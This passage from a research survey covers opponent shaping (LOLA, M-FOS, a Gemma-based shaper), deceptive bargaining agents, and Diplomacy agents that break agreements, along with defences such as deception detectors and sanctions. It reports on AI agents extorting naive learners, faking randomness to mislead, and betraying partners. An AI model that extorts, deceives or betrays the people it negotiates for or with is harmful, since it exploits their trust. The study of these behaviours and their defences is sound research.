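However, refusing lowers Y's payoff against an extortioner that isn't deterred, to an average of 1.67 at p = 0.73, compared with 1.91 for yielding every time. The policy therefore benefits Y only if enough counterparts predict it before choosing their demands, and it doesn't deter those that commit to a demand without predicting Y's response. Some negotiations will also break down if the two sides disagree about what is fair, such as when one sincerely believes it deserves $6 and the other thinks $5 is right. A small disagreement causes few breakdowns, since a responder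 needs to refuse a demand for $5.10 only about 2% of the time.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Press and Dyson worked out their strategy by algebra, but a program can also learn to influence a counterpart that is itself learning. In this approach, called opponent shaping, the program chooses actions for their effect on what the counterpart will learn to do. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for it called LOLA.

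Each agent's behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these could set an agent's probability of cooperating after each possible outcome. V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected payoffs, which depend on both sets of numbers. A naive agent 1 takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest:

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

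The gradient ∇₁V₁ is that direction, and δ is the step size. The calculation holds θ₂ fixed even though agent 2 is changing it.

LOLA first predicts agent 2's next step, assuming that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η:

predicted change in θ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

Then it asks what agent 1 would earn after that step. For a small step, the answer is approximately agent 1's present payoff plus the predicted change in θ₂ multiplied by the effect of such a change on V₁. The predicted change itself depends on θ₁, because agent 1's behaviour determines what pays for agent 2. LOLA takes that dependence into account when it works out how to change θ₁, which is what "differentiating through" the counterpart's learning step means. The resulting update is

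change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ is how agent 1's payoff changes with agent 2's behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how agent 2's learning changes with agent 1's behaviour. Their product moves agent 1 towards behaviour that leads agent 2 to learn to do what benefits agent 1.

An invented example shows how this works. A favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. Agent 2 does favours at a rate y, and agent 1 returns a share x of them, so

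V₁ = 3y − xy
V₂ = 3xy − y

A naive agent 1 learns only that returning favours lowers its own payoff, so it reduces x. Once x falls below 1/3, agent 2 loses by doing favours and learns to stop, and both agents end up with nothing.

For a LOLA agent, the extra term is η × (3 − x) × 3, where 3 − x is what agent 1 gains from another favour and the final 3 is how strongly extra repayment encourages agent 2 to do favours. If x and y are both 0.5 and η is 0.1, the naive term is −0.5 and the extra term is 0.75, so agent 1 starts to return more favours. But if agent 2 is naive and both take small steps of the same size, they settle at x = 1/3 and y = 0.8, where agent 2 makes nothing from its favours and agent 1 averages 2.13. Each would have made 2 if agent 2 had always done favours and agent 1 had returned them all.

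### Cooperation with equals, extortion of naive learners

Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 0 and its victim −3. Naive learners ended up defecting and averaged about −2. LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat and cooperated. The exact version of LOLA requires access to the counterpart's parameters, but Foerster and colleagues also made a version that estimates them from the counterpart's behaviour, and it learned to cooperate in a small grid-world game.

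"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tested whether a more sophisticated agent could exploit LOLA by differentiating through LOLA's update. The agent gained nothing, and the paper concluded that LOLA was robust against this kind of exploitation, but a different kind of exploiter later succeeded.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that looks much further ahead than one learning step. M-FOS treats each whole game as a single move in a larger game. Between games, the counterpart updates its strategy by whatever learning rule it uses, and M-FOS chooses its own strategy for the next game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this continues for 100 updates, and M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise its total payoff over all of them. It doesn't need to know the counterpart's learning rule, because it learns from experience how the counterpart's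 strategy tends to change.

The table gives average payoffs in the same version of the prisoner's dilemma, from a tournament that Lu and colleagues ran.

| First agent and second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
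| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA got more than its naive counterpart, but the naive learner still did better than it would have against another naive learner. M-FOS was much more exploitative. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and outright defection. The naive learner ended up with less than −2, the score it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Its updates were too small to reach the best reply before M-FOS changed strategy again. Against a counterpart that could see M-FOS's next strategy and find the best reply to it, M-FOS learned something close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71.

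The table's result against LOLA depends on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues used two optimisation methods and reported the better score. The version trained with a genetic algorithm exploited LOLA, but the version trained with standard reinforcement learning did not, finishing at −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02. The first result is still enough to show that LOLA can be exploited.

M-FOS also exploited a naive learner in Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a small grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. M-FOS scored 44.26 and the naive learner scored −24.62. When paired with their own kind, naive learners scored 4.25 each and M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each.

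### When both sides expect the other to yield

LOLA's worst result came in Chicken, with the payoffs of 1, −1 and −100 given above. Against a naive learner, LOLA went straight and won, scoring 0.94 to the naive learner's −0.97. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, while two naive learners averaged about 0. The two players' payoffs sum to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the LOLA agents crashed in about 86% of their play.

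This is clear evidence of escalation caused by an opponent model. Each LOLA agent assumed that the other was a naive learner that would swerve under pressure, so both kept going straight. They behaved much like the drivers in a commitment race, although neither had decided to commit. M-FOS did better against itself, averaging −0.01. When M-FOS started from a random strategy against LOLA, it gave way and scored −0.94. When it could choose its opening strategy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5, so moving first mattered here too.

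*COLA* (2022) describes LOLA's behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape its counterpart without having to adapt in turn. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) likewise attributes LOLA's failures to agents acting on the assumption that their opponents will respond. Its remedy, according to *LOQA* (2024), is to combine LOLA with a more stable method that also looks ahead.

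### Rewarding a counterpart that has behaved well

Later methods try to make shaping more efficient and reliable. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent whose memory covers many games, so that it can detect how its counterpart's play changes from one game to the next. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of games played in parallel, so one move by the agent can affect the learner's later behaviour in every game in the batch. The new method credits the move with all of these effects. M-FOS puts too much weight on the current game, which can hide the benefit of influencing the counterpart.

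Meulemans and colleagues also explain how shaping can lead to both extortion and cooperation. Learning-aware agents learn to extort naive learners, though they must still reward some cooperation. When two such agents meet and continue learning, each earns more by cooperating more, so their extortion gives way to cooperation. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in a similar sequence, first pairing it with naive learners and then gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents.

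*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) builds reciprocity into the learning rule more directly. An action's advantage is how much better its outcome is for an agent than the agent's average outcome in the same situation. The rule multiplies the agent's own advantages so far by the counterpart's advantage from the current action. The agent therefore becomes more likely to help the counterpart when the encounter has gone well for the agent, and more likely to hurt it when the encounter has gone badly. Duque and colleagues show that earlier shaping methods do something similar implicitly.

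One of their tests is a negotiation game in which two agents bid for items they value differently, and the game splits contested items in proportion to the bids. Suppose there are five apples and five pears. A values each apple at 10 and each pear at 1, and B has the opposite values. If each asks only for the fruit it prefers, both score 50. If both ask for everything, they split each kind evenly and score 27.5. If A asks for everything while B asks only for pears, A scores 52.5 and B scores 25. Each agent scores more by asking for everything, whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

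Duque and colleagues report that agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated in this game and resisted exploitation by greedy agents, while naive learners tended to ask for too much. To cooperate, the agents needed both to know what their counterpart valued and to have a reason not to take it.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape another, meaning influence how it learns. Both were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and each made a move by producing a single letter. One copy, the naive learner, saw the rules and the result of the previous round, and updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, was trained with a method called ShapeLLM and also saw a running count of the outcomes over five successive games. It updated only after all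 five, so the naive learner had already updated several times by then.

The researchers used five games. In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. They also ran a modified prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation, twice the normal reward. In the ordinary version, a lone defector received 4 instead of 5. The table shows the average rewards per round after training.

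| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper came close to the maximum score of 4 by defecting almost all the time while its counterpart cooperated. To get there, it first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the counterpart cooperating, and finally reduced it again. Counterparts that started out more cooperative did slightly worse, scoring 0.01 if they began by cooperating about 75% of the time and 0.07 if they began at about 25%. The scores come from games played after training, so they don't show how long a counterpart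 that continued to learn would keep cooperating.

The shaper's extra information could have explained its advantage, so Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this by giving one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current game. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where both still scored 1.00, and almost none in matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner scored 2.60 and its counterpart 1.38, a gap that resembled shaping but came from the starting conditions. When the researchers changed the letters that the counterpart used for its moves, and so its initial tendencies, the better-informed learner scored 1.00 and the counterpart 3.00.

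Extra information within a single game therefore can't explain the shaper's advantage, but something other than opponent modelling still could. The shaper also remembered earlier games and updated less often than its counterpart. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, its learning rate was also a tenth of the counterpart's. Hilbe and colleagues note that extortion can succeed when the extortioner is stubborn or changes its strategy more slowly than its victim. Testing a naive learner that updated as slowly as the shaper would have shown how much of the advantage came from stubbornness. This comparison matters most in Chicken, where refusing to swerve is often enough to win.

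The experiment also differs a lot from real negotiation. It used one small model, which was far behind the leading models even at the time, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. If they could, a shaper could make promises and threats, and its counterpart could ask what it was doing.

### The side that adapts

In these experiments, the exploited agent adapts without modelling its counterpart's influence on it. It may predict the counterpart's next move well but miss that the counterpart chooses moves partly to change what the agent learns. The same weakness can appear when an agent learns from a counterpart's record, as when language models build and exploit reputations in simulated nuclear crises.

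An agent that models how the other side learns can still be exploited. LOLA predicts how its counterpart will learn in response to it, but not how the counterpart is shaping LOLA's own learning, and the genetic version of M-FOS exploited this.

Being open to influence can lower or raise a naive learner's reward, depending on the shaper's payoffs. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper reduced its counterpart's reward to 0.10, from the 1.00 it earned with another naive learner. In a modified game where only the shaper's payoff had changed, the same kind of learner earned 2.86. An agent that always defected would have scored at least 1 against the first shaper, but it would also have missed the cooperation that the second was trying to teach.

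## Bargainers that reason about each other's reasoning

M-FOS and ShapeLLM learned by trial and error how to influence a counterpart. A bargainer can also work this out before it acts, by predicting what its counterpart will conclude from each possible offer. Researchers have built simulated bargainers that reason this way to a fixed depth, so they can deepen one agent's reasoning while keeping the rest of the game the same. If a bargainer knows that its counterpart treats its offers as evidence, it can use them to show what it wants or to mislead.

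### Offers as messages

Colored Trails is a negotiation game in which two players each try to reach a goal tile on a board of coloured tiles. Each player holds some coloured chips, and moving onto a tile uses up a chip of the same colour. Players often lack the chips they need, so they take turns proposing trades. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) uses a version in which neither player knows the other's goal.

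Suppose A needs a red chip and B holds two. If A reasons at order 0, it learns only which offers B accepts. When B refuses to give a red chip for a blue one, A lowers its estimate of the chance that B will accept similar offers and tries something else, without inferring why B refused.

A first-order agent A puts itself in B's position. When B asks for a green chip, A works out which possible goal tiles would make the trade worthwhile for B. A then considers goals that B could reach without green less likely, and can now offer green for red.

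If A is of order 2, it also considers that B may be interpreting A's offers the same way. A can then open with a request that makes sense only for a player with A's goal, so that B learns what A needs and can suggest a trade A hadn't thought of.

De Weerd and colleagues found that order 1 was of limited use to their agents, while order 2 helped them greatly because it let them reason about how to communicate their interests. The partner need not lose out, since both players gain if they find a good trade sooner. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) also lists negotiations with incomplete information among the settings where higher orders are especially useful.

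### A buyer that hides its taste

The same ability works differently when the two sides' interests conflict. In a simulation by Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it while a seller watches. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer has to buy one. The two meet only once. If r is the value of a fruit to the buyer, d its distance and m its price, the payoffs are

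buyer's payoff = (r − d) for the first fruit + (r − m) for the second
seller's payoff = m for the fruit sold

The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, and so do the distances and the prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values.

Alon and colleagues number their simplest buyer −1, so each of their levels is one lower than the corresponding order of theory of mind. That buyer, of order 0, chooses the fruit that is worth more to it after subtracting the walk, and does not model the seller. The order-1 seller infers how much the buyer values the fruit from its choice. A buyer that walks 8 steps for an apple probably values it at 8 or more, so the seller prices apples just below 8.

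An order-2 buyer plans its first choice around this inference. In an invented example where nobody makes random errors, the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5. If the buyer takes the orange, it gains 0.5. The seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 and charges 9, so the buyer gains another 0.5 and finishes with 1. If the buyer takes the apple, it loses 0.5, but the seller concludes only that the apple is worth between 1 and 10 and prices each fruit at about 5. The buyer then gets the orange for 5 and finishes with 4, while the seller earns 5 instead of 9.

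When one fruit was within about two steps, the simulated order-2 buyer took that fruit regardless of its preference. When the apple was 7 steps away, the buyer usually took it only if it valued the apple at 7.5 or more, rather than 7 or more. By choosing the orange in borderline cases, it made the seller overestimate how much it liked oranges and got a discount on apples.

The order-3 seller expects these tricks. If the buyer takes the nearer fruit, this seller learns nothing and prices both fruits the same. If the buyer takes the farther fruit, the seller treats this as stronger evidence than the order-1 seller would, because a bluffing buyer would rarely walk so far. An order-4 buyer can do little to deceive this seller and behaves much like the order-2 buyer. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off in settings like this.

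Scepticism corrects the seller's beliefs but can't recover the information the buyer has hidden. In the example with the nearby apple, a sceptical seller would still charge about 5 for each fruit, and the buyer would still finish with 4. Both sellers lose the 4 points they could have charged if the buyer had chosen honestly.

### The cost of seeing tricks everywhere

Each agent in this hierarchy assumes that its counterpart reasons exactly one order below it, so an order-3 seller mistakes an honest buyer for a bluffer. Suppose an honest buyer values the apple at 7.2 and the orange at 2.8, and walks 7 steps for the apple. An order-1 seller would charge about 7 and sell the apple. An order-3 seller thinks that only a buyer who values the apple at 7.5 or more would have walked so far, so it charges 7.5 for the apple and 2.5 for the orange. The honest buyer is now better off with the orange,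 and the seller earns 2.5 instead of 7.

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in a repeated ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of 1 unit of money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The simplest senders have no model of the receiver. One type makes random offers. Another has a reservation value for its own share, such as 0.1 or 0.5, and offers less after an acceptance and more after a refusal.

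The order-1 receiver tries to work out which of these senders it faces. It refuses a haggler's low offers until they stop improving, but accepts any offer from a random sender because refusing achieves nothing.

The order-2 sender takes advantage of this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a haggler almost never does. In a companion simulation with slightly noisy choices, a haggler would open with an offer of 0.5 about 0.4% of the time, while a random sender choosing among eleven possible offers would do so 9% of the time. If a receiver initially considered three types equally likely (random, haggler with 0.1 and haggler with 0.5), that one offer would raise its probability that the sender is random from 33% to 91%. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, which doesn't look suspicious because a random sender makes every offer with equal probability.

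*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) reports 12-round simulations in which the receiver believed throughout that the sender was random. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's reservation value. This is exploitation in the strict sense, because the sender could simulate exactly how the receiver would update its beliefs and chose its offers accordingly. The deception required the sender to open with a generous offer.

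An order-3 receiver knows about this ruse and can resist it. But the 2024 paper on paranoia found that overcautious agents mistake sincere partners for tricksters and lose money. For example, a sender that insists on keeping half can never offer more than 0.5. If a suspicious receiver refuses that offer for the last four rounds because it thinks the sender is holding out, each side loses 2. The receiver's model causes this breakdown even though neither side has deceived the other. Alon and colleagues compare this to a person who waves to a friend, gets no response and concludes that the friend is ignoring them, when the friend hasn't seen them.

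Adding depth is therefore an uncertain defence. An agent can be fooled if it reasons too shallowly for its counterpart, but too much depth can lead it to misjudge an honest partner. Deeper reasoning also requires much more computation, because the number of planning problems grows exponentially with depth. Two other defences limit the damage if the opponent model is wrong.

### Noticing that the model doesn't fit

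A receiver that cannot understand a trick may still notice that it is earning less than it should. Alon and colleagues built this idea into an agent called ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). The agent keeps its ordinary opponent model but checks it in two ways after every round.

One check tests whether the counterpart's behaviour is typical of any type the agent knows. If the counterpart's choices don't depend on earlier rounds, the agent can compare how often each action has occurred with how often it would be expected from each known type. If they do, the agent simulates many sequences of play by each known type and compresses them with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. It then compresses the real sequence and checks whether that sequence shrinks by an unusual amount. A sender that pretends to be random but keeps repeating the same low offer produces a sequence that shrinks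 more than a random sender's would.

The other check compares the agent's total earnings with what it would have earned from each known type. A receiver that accepts everything from a random sender should average about 0.5 a round, or 6 over 12 rounds. If the receiver requires its total to fall between the 30th and 70th percentiles of its simulations, it must finish with roughly 5.4 to 6.6. A deceiver that wants to look random to the end must therefore give the receiver nearly half the money.

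Once a type fails either check, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game. When it has ruled out every type, it stops using its model and switches to a fixed defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is a grim trigger, under which the receiver refuses every later offer. Refusing hurts the receiver too, but a sender that can predict this response has a reason to avoid triggering it.

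With one pair of settings, the detector cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make some generous ones. Eventually it repeated itself too often and the receiver ended the interaction. A sender that wanted to keep at least half would play only when the detector's checks were loose, because passing stricter ones would have reduced its earnings too much.

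A smaller gap between the two sides doesn't mean the receiver earned more. Some settings barely affected its earnings against the deceiver that would settle for 0.1, while others cut them by more than half. Alon and colleagues describe the result as more equitable but potentially less lucrative. No single setting was best against every sender.

The alarm also harms honest counterparts. By construction, a random sender's total falls outside the 30th-to-70th-percentile range about 60% of the time at any one check, and one failure is enough to rule it out. In the simulations, strict settings made the receiver reject random senders and earn very little from them. The threat can't deter a random sender, because such a sender doesn't respond to anything the receiver does. The alarm can also go off when the counterpart reasons less deeply than the agent expects, or is unexpectedly generous.

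Permanent refusal is retaliation, so the detector is relevant to escalation as well as exploitability. Refusal can deter a deceiver that foresees it, but after a false alarm it turns a misunderstanding into a lasting conflict. Alon and colleagues point out that a warning might be enough if the parties can talk. They also suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with an estimate of how well the behaviour fits, and giving the agent models of all the lower orders instead of only the one directly below it. Any of these changes would allow a milder response, but a deceiver that knows the rules could exploit it.

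The detector has also worked in a zero-sum game with two possible payoff tables, where only one player knows which table is in force. The uninformed player tries to infer the table from the informed player's moves. Here are the informed player's payoffs per round once play has settled.

| Informed player | Uninformed player | Informed player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0, plays openly | Order 1, infers the table from the moves | 0 |
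| Order 2, acts as if the other table were in force | Order 1, infers the wrong table | 4 |
| Order 2, tries the same bluff | Order 3, sees through it | −2 |
| Order 2, with the detector | Order 3 | 0 |

The bluffer in the third row cannot account for its losses because it can only model an opponent that believes the bluff. The detector flags that the opponent's moves don't fit this model, and the agent switches to minimax, the policy with the best worst-case result. This stops the losses without requiring the agent to reason more deeply.

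### Trusting the model only part of the time

The detector waits for signs that the model is wrong, but an agent can also prepare for this before the game begins. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) showed this with poker programs. The method uses a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however it likes. The agent finds an equilibrium of this game and plays its own side of it, which the paper calls a restricted Nash response. This is the best response to the model when p is 1 and an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0.

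For example, suppose an agent is playing rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and its model predicts that the opponent always plays rock. The solution to the modified game has three cases.

| Trust in the model, p | What the agent plays | Average payoff if the model is right | Average loss to an opponent that knows the agent's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
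| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

In the middle case, the agent gets two thirds of the possible gain while taking one third of the risk. It sometimes plays rock because an opponent that is free to choose would play scissors against paper.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy can do better against the model without being more exploitable. Suppose the agent plays a restricted Nash response whose exploitability is ε, and v is what perfect play would guarantee. Its payoff in the modified game is

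p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (v − ε)

Any alternative strategy that is no more exploitable earns at least v − ε when the opponent is free. If it also did better against the model, it would have a higher total, and the agent would already have chosen it. An agent can therefore decide how much risk to accept and set p to match.

The poker experiments show how badly an agent can do if it relies fully on its model. The game was two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. Results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player that always folds loses 750. For each of seven programs, Johanson and colleagues built an approximate best response from a record of its play, as well as a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100. The averages cover these seven programs and an eighth that played close to equilibrium.

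| Target program | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The best responses beat their targets but did poorly against almost every other opponent. An opponent could win more from A60 than from a player that always folded, yet A60 beat every best response except the one designed for it. The restricted responses won less from A60 and A80, the two weakest programs, but all seven had a positive average.

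The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 without modelling its opponents, so the restricted responses were only slightly better on average, and three of them were worse. The response to A60 had the highest average, 78, mostly because it won 582 from A60 itself. Against the other seven programs, it averaged about 7, compared with about 51 for the near-equilibrium program. Modelling the opponent therefore helped most when the opponent was weak and the agent had identified it correctly.

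An agent that can't identify its opponent in advance can try several responses and see which works. Johanson and colleagues combined four restricted responses in this way and tested them in 1,000-hand matches against two unfamiliar programs. The mixture won more than the near-equilibrium program, but a similar mixture of best responses performed poorly.

The models also needed a lot of data, usually 5 million hands and at least 1 million. A negotiator may have seen only a few offers from its counterpart, and may have far more evidence about some issues than others. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* addressed this problem by letting the agent trust its model more at decision points where it has more observations.

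Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2012) showed that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without overall risk, provided it stakes only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Suppose the agent plays an equilibrium strategy in a repeated zero-sum game and gains 3 points on average from the opponent's errors. It can then risk up to 3 points trying to exploit the opponent. If the apparent weakness was a trap, the agent still gets, on average, at least what equilibrium play guarantees.

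An agent can exploit an opponent without risk only if the opponent can make mistakes that lose points even to an equilibrium strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has no such mistakes, because an agent that plays each move a third of the time averages zero against everyone. An opponent that always plays rock may be easy to beat, but the agent has to take some risk to do so.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over to bargaining

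These guarantees depend on features of two-player zero-sum games that bargaining lacks. In the proof for restricted Nash responses, a free opponent that maximises its own payoff must also minimise the agent's. In bargaining, the other side may do best by making a deal that helps both, so its best response is often not the one that hurts the agent most.

Guarding against the worst case also helps little in bargaining, because the worst thing a counterpart can do is refuse every offer. An agent dividing 10 with such a counterpart gets nothing whether it asks for 2 or 8. Every proposal has the same worst case, so comparing worst cases can't help the agent choose. Alon and colleagues therefore use minimax only in their zero-sum game, and say that it isn't rational where the players' interests partly overlap.

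Bargainers also have no single equilibrium to rely on. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a given player the same payoff, and an equilibrium strategy remains safe even if the opponent follows a different equilibrium. Suppose instead that two bargainers state their demands at the same time and get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. Demands of 6 and 4 are an equilibrium, and so are 4 and 6. If each bargainer follows the equilibrium that favours it, both demand 6 and neither gets anything.

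A bargainer can still use the idea of trusting a model only part of the time, but without the guarantee. In the division-of-10 example, suppose again that three in ten counterparts really need 6. Suppose also that each counterpart is bound to be honest with probability p and otherwise bluffs whenever bluffing would get it more. Believing a claim of 6 is then better than offering 2 only when p is above about 57%. But a bargainer usually has little evidence for estimating p, unlike a poker program with millions of recorded hands, and some of that evidence comes from counterparts that benefit if the bargainer's estimate is high.

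## Diplomacy: predicting intentions and being betrayed

The board game Diplomacy gives bargainers more evidence about one another, because each promise is followed by a move that keeps or breaks it. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Their agreements aren't binding. All units are equally strong, so players need one another's help. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither succeeds. Red gets in if a unit in Picardy supports the move. That unit may belong to a different player, so much of the talk is about who will support whom. Researchers also use a "no-press" version, in which the players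 can't talk.

### The value of an agreement

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with DeepMind agents that played without talking and had learned first from human games, then by trial and error. One neural network gives the probability of each move a player might make, and another estimates every player's chance of winning from a given position. Even these silent agents model their opponents by sampling the other players' likely moves, and they choose the reply that does best on average.

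The researchers then let agents make contracts about the next turn, which were binding at first. In one version, the only contract available was a peace agreement, under which neither side could enter the other's provinces or supply centres, or help anyone else do so. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulated the next turn many times with both sides free to make any move, and again with both sides keeping the peace. It proposed the contract if its average chance of winning was higher with peace, and the contract took effect if both sides proposed it.

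In the other version, a contract specifies exactly what every unit on both sides will do. An agent can make only one such contract per turn, so it has to offer terms that its partner will prefer to other offers. It scores each possible contract by a formula from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution:

score = (A's chance with the contract − A's chance without it) × (B's chance with the contract − B's chance without it)

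Suppose A has a 15% chance of winning without a deal and B has 10%. A contract that raises these to 20% and 12% scores 5 × 2 = 10. One that raises them to 18% and 14% scores 3 × 4 = 12, so A proposes the second even though the first is better for A. If B could get 13% from a deal with C, the first contract would give B less than that, and the second would score only 3 × 1 = 3. The agents simulate such alternatives before they choose.

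Agents with peace contracts won up to 56% more often than silent agents, and agents with exact-move contracts won up to 2.49 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could make contracts. All the agents used the same networks and the same method of choosing moves, so the gain came from coordination. Contracts let an agent change a neighbour's move instead of only reacting to the move it expects.

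### Partners that expect a promise to hold

The same agents did badly when contracts were no longer binding. After an agreement, a negotiator simulates only the moves the contract allows its partner, so its opponent model gives betrayal a probability of zero. This is equivalent to trusting the opponent model completely in the poker experiments.

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of deviator to exploit this. A Simple Deviator makes agreements and then chooses its move as if it had made none. A Conditional Deviator predicts that its partner will keep the agreement, then compares the best move that breaks it with the best move that honours it. For example, if a partner has moved an army away from the border because of a peace agreement, the deviator may be able to take an undefended supply centre.

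Both kinds of deviator beat the honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. Their advantage was larger because they used an accurate prediction of what their victims would do.

A win ratio makes the harm to each victim look larger than it is, though, because the victims share the loss. Suppose one deviator wins three times as often as each of six honest players, and every game has a winner. The deviator wins a third of the games and each honest player wins 11.1%, down from the 14.3% it would win if all seven players won equally often.

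### Punishing a breach

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences, both of which last until the end of the game. Binary Negotiators stop making agreements with a player that has broken one with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to hurt the deviator, by choosing the move with the highest value of

own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning

A Sanctioning Agent will therefore accept a 2-point fall in its own chance if this reduces the deviator's chance by 3 points.

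| First side | Second side | First side's win rate compared with the second's |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators with peace contracts | Silent agents | Up to 1.56 times |
| Negotiators with exact-move contracts | Silent agents | Up to 2.49 times |
| Conditional Deviators | Honest negotiators | Two to three times |
| Conditional Deviators | Binary Negotiators | Much closer; higher only in some mixes of players |
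| Conditional Deviators | Sanctioning Agents | Lower when Sanctioning Agents are the majority |
| Learned Deviator | Six Sanctioning Agents | 1.017 times (peace), 1.010 times (exact moves) |

The Learned Deviator, in the last row, keeps its agreements until a breach would bring a large enough immediate gain and its partners are too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tried many thresholds for both conditions and kept those that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents. With peace contracts, the resulting agent honoured 99.8% of its agreements. In the games where it broke one, the first breach came on average at turn 82 of 101. It won 53.1% of those games, but this doesn't measure the benefit of betrayal, because the agent waited for a favourable position.

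Its advantage over the Sanctioning Agents may not be real. With about 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds, chance alone could produce a gap of 1% or 2%, and the researchers report the pair that did best. Either way, the threat of punishment removed nearly all the profit from betrayal.

Deterrence works here because the deviator can adapt to it. A Conditional Deviator breaks agreements whenever the next turn looks better for it, without considering the punishment. Against such an agent, sanctions lead to conflict that lasts for the rest of the game and also harms the punisher. Kramár and colleagues measured who won, but not how far the sanctions escalated the fighting. The punishments were also permanent, so it is unclear whether a shorter one would deter just as well.

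Punishment may also be hard to sustain. Sanctioning Agents give up more by punishing when many players break agreements, which gives them a reason to stop. They could also gain by breaking agreements themselves. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only close to an equilibrium, and suggest that repeated games or reputations might help keep cooperation stable.

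### How Cicero predicts what people will do

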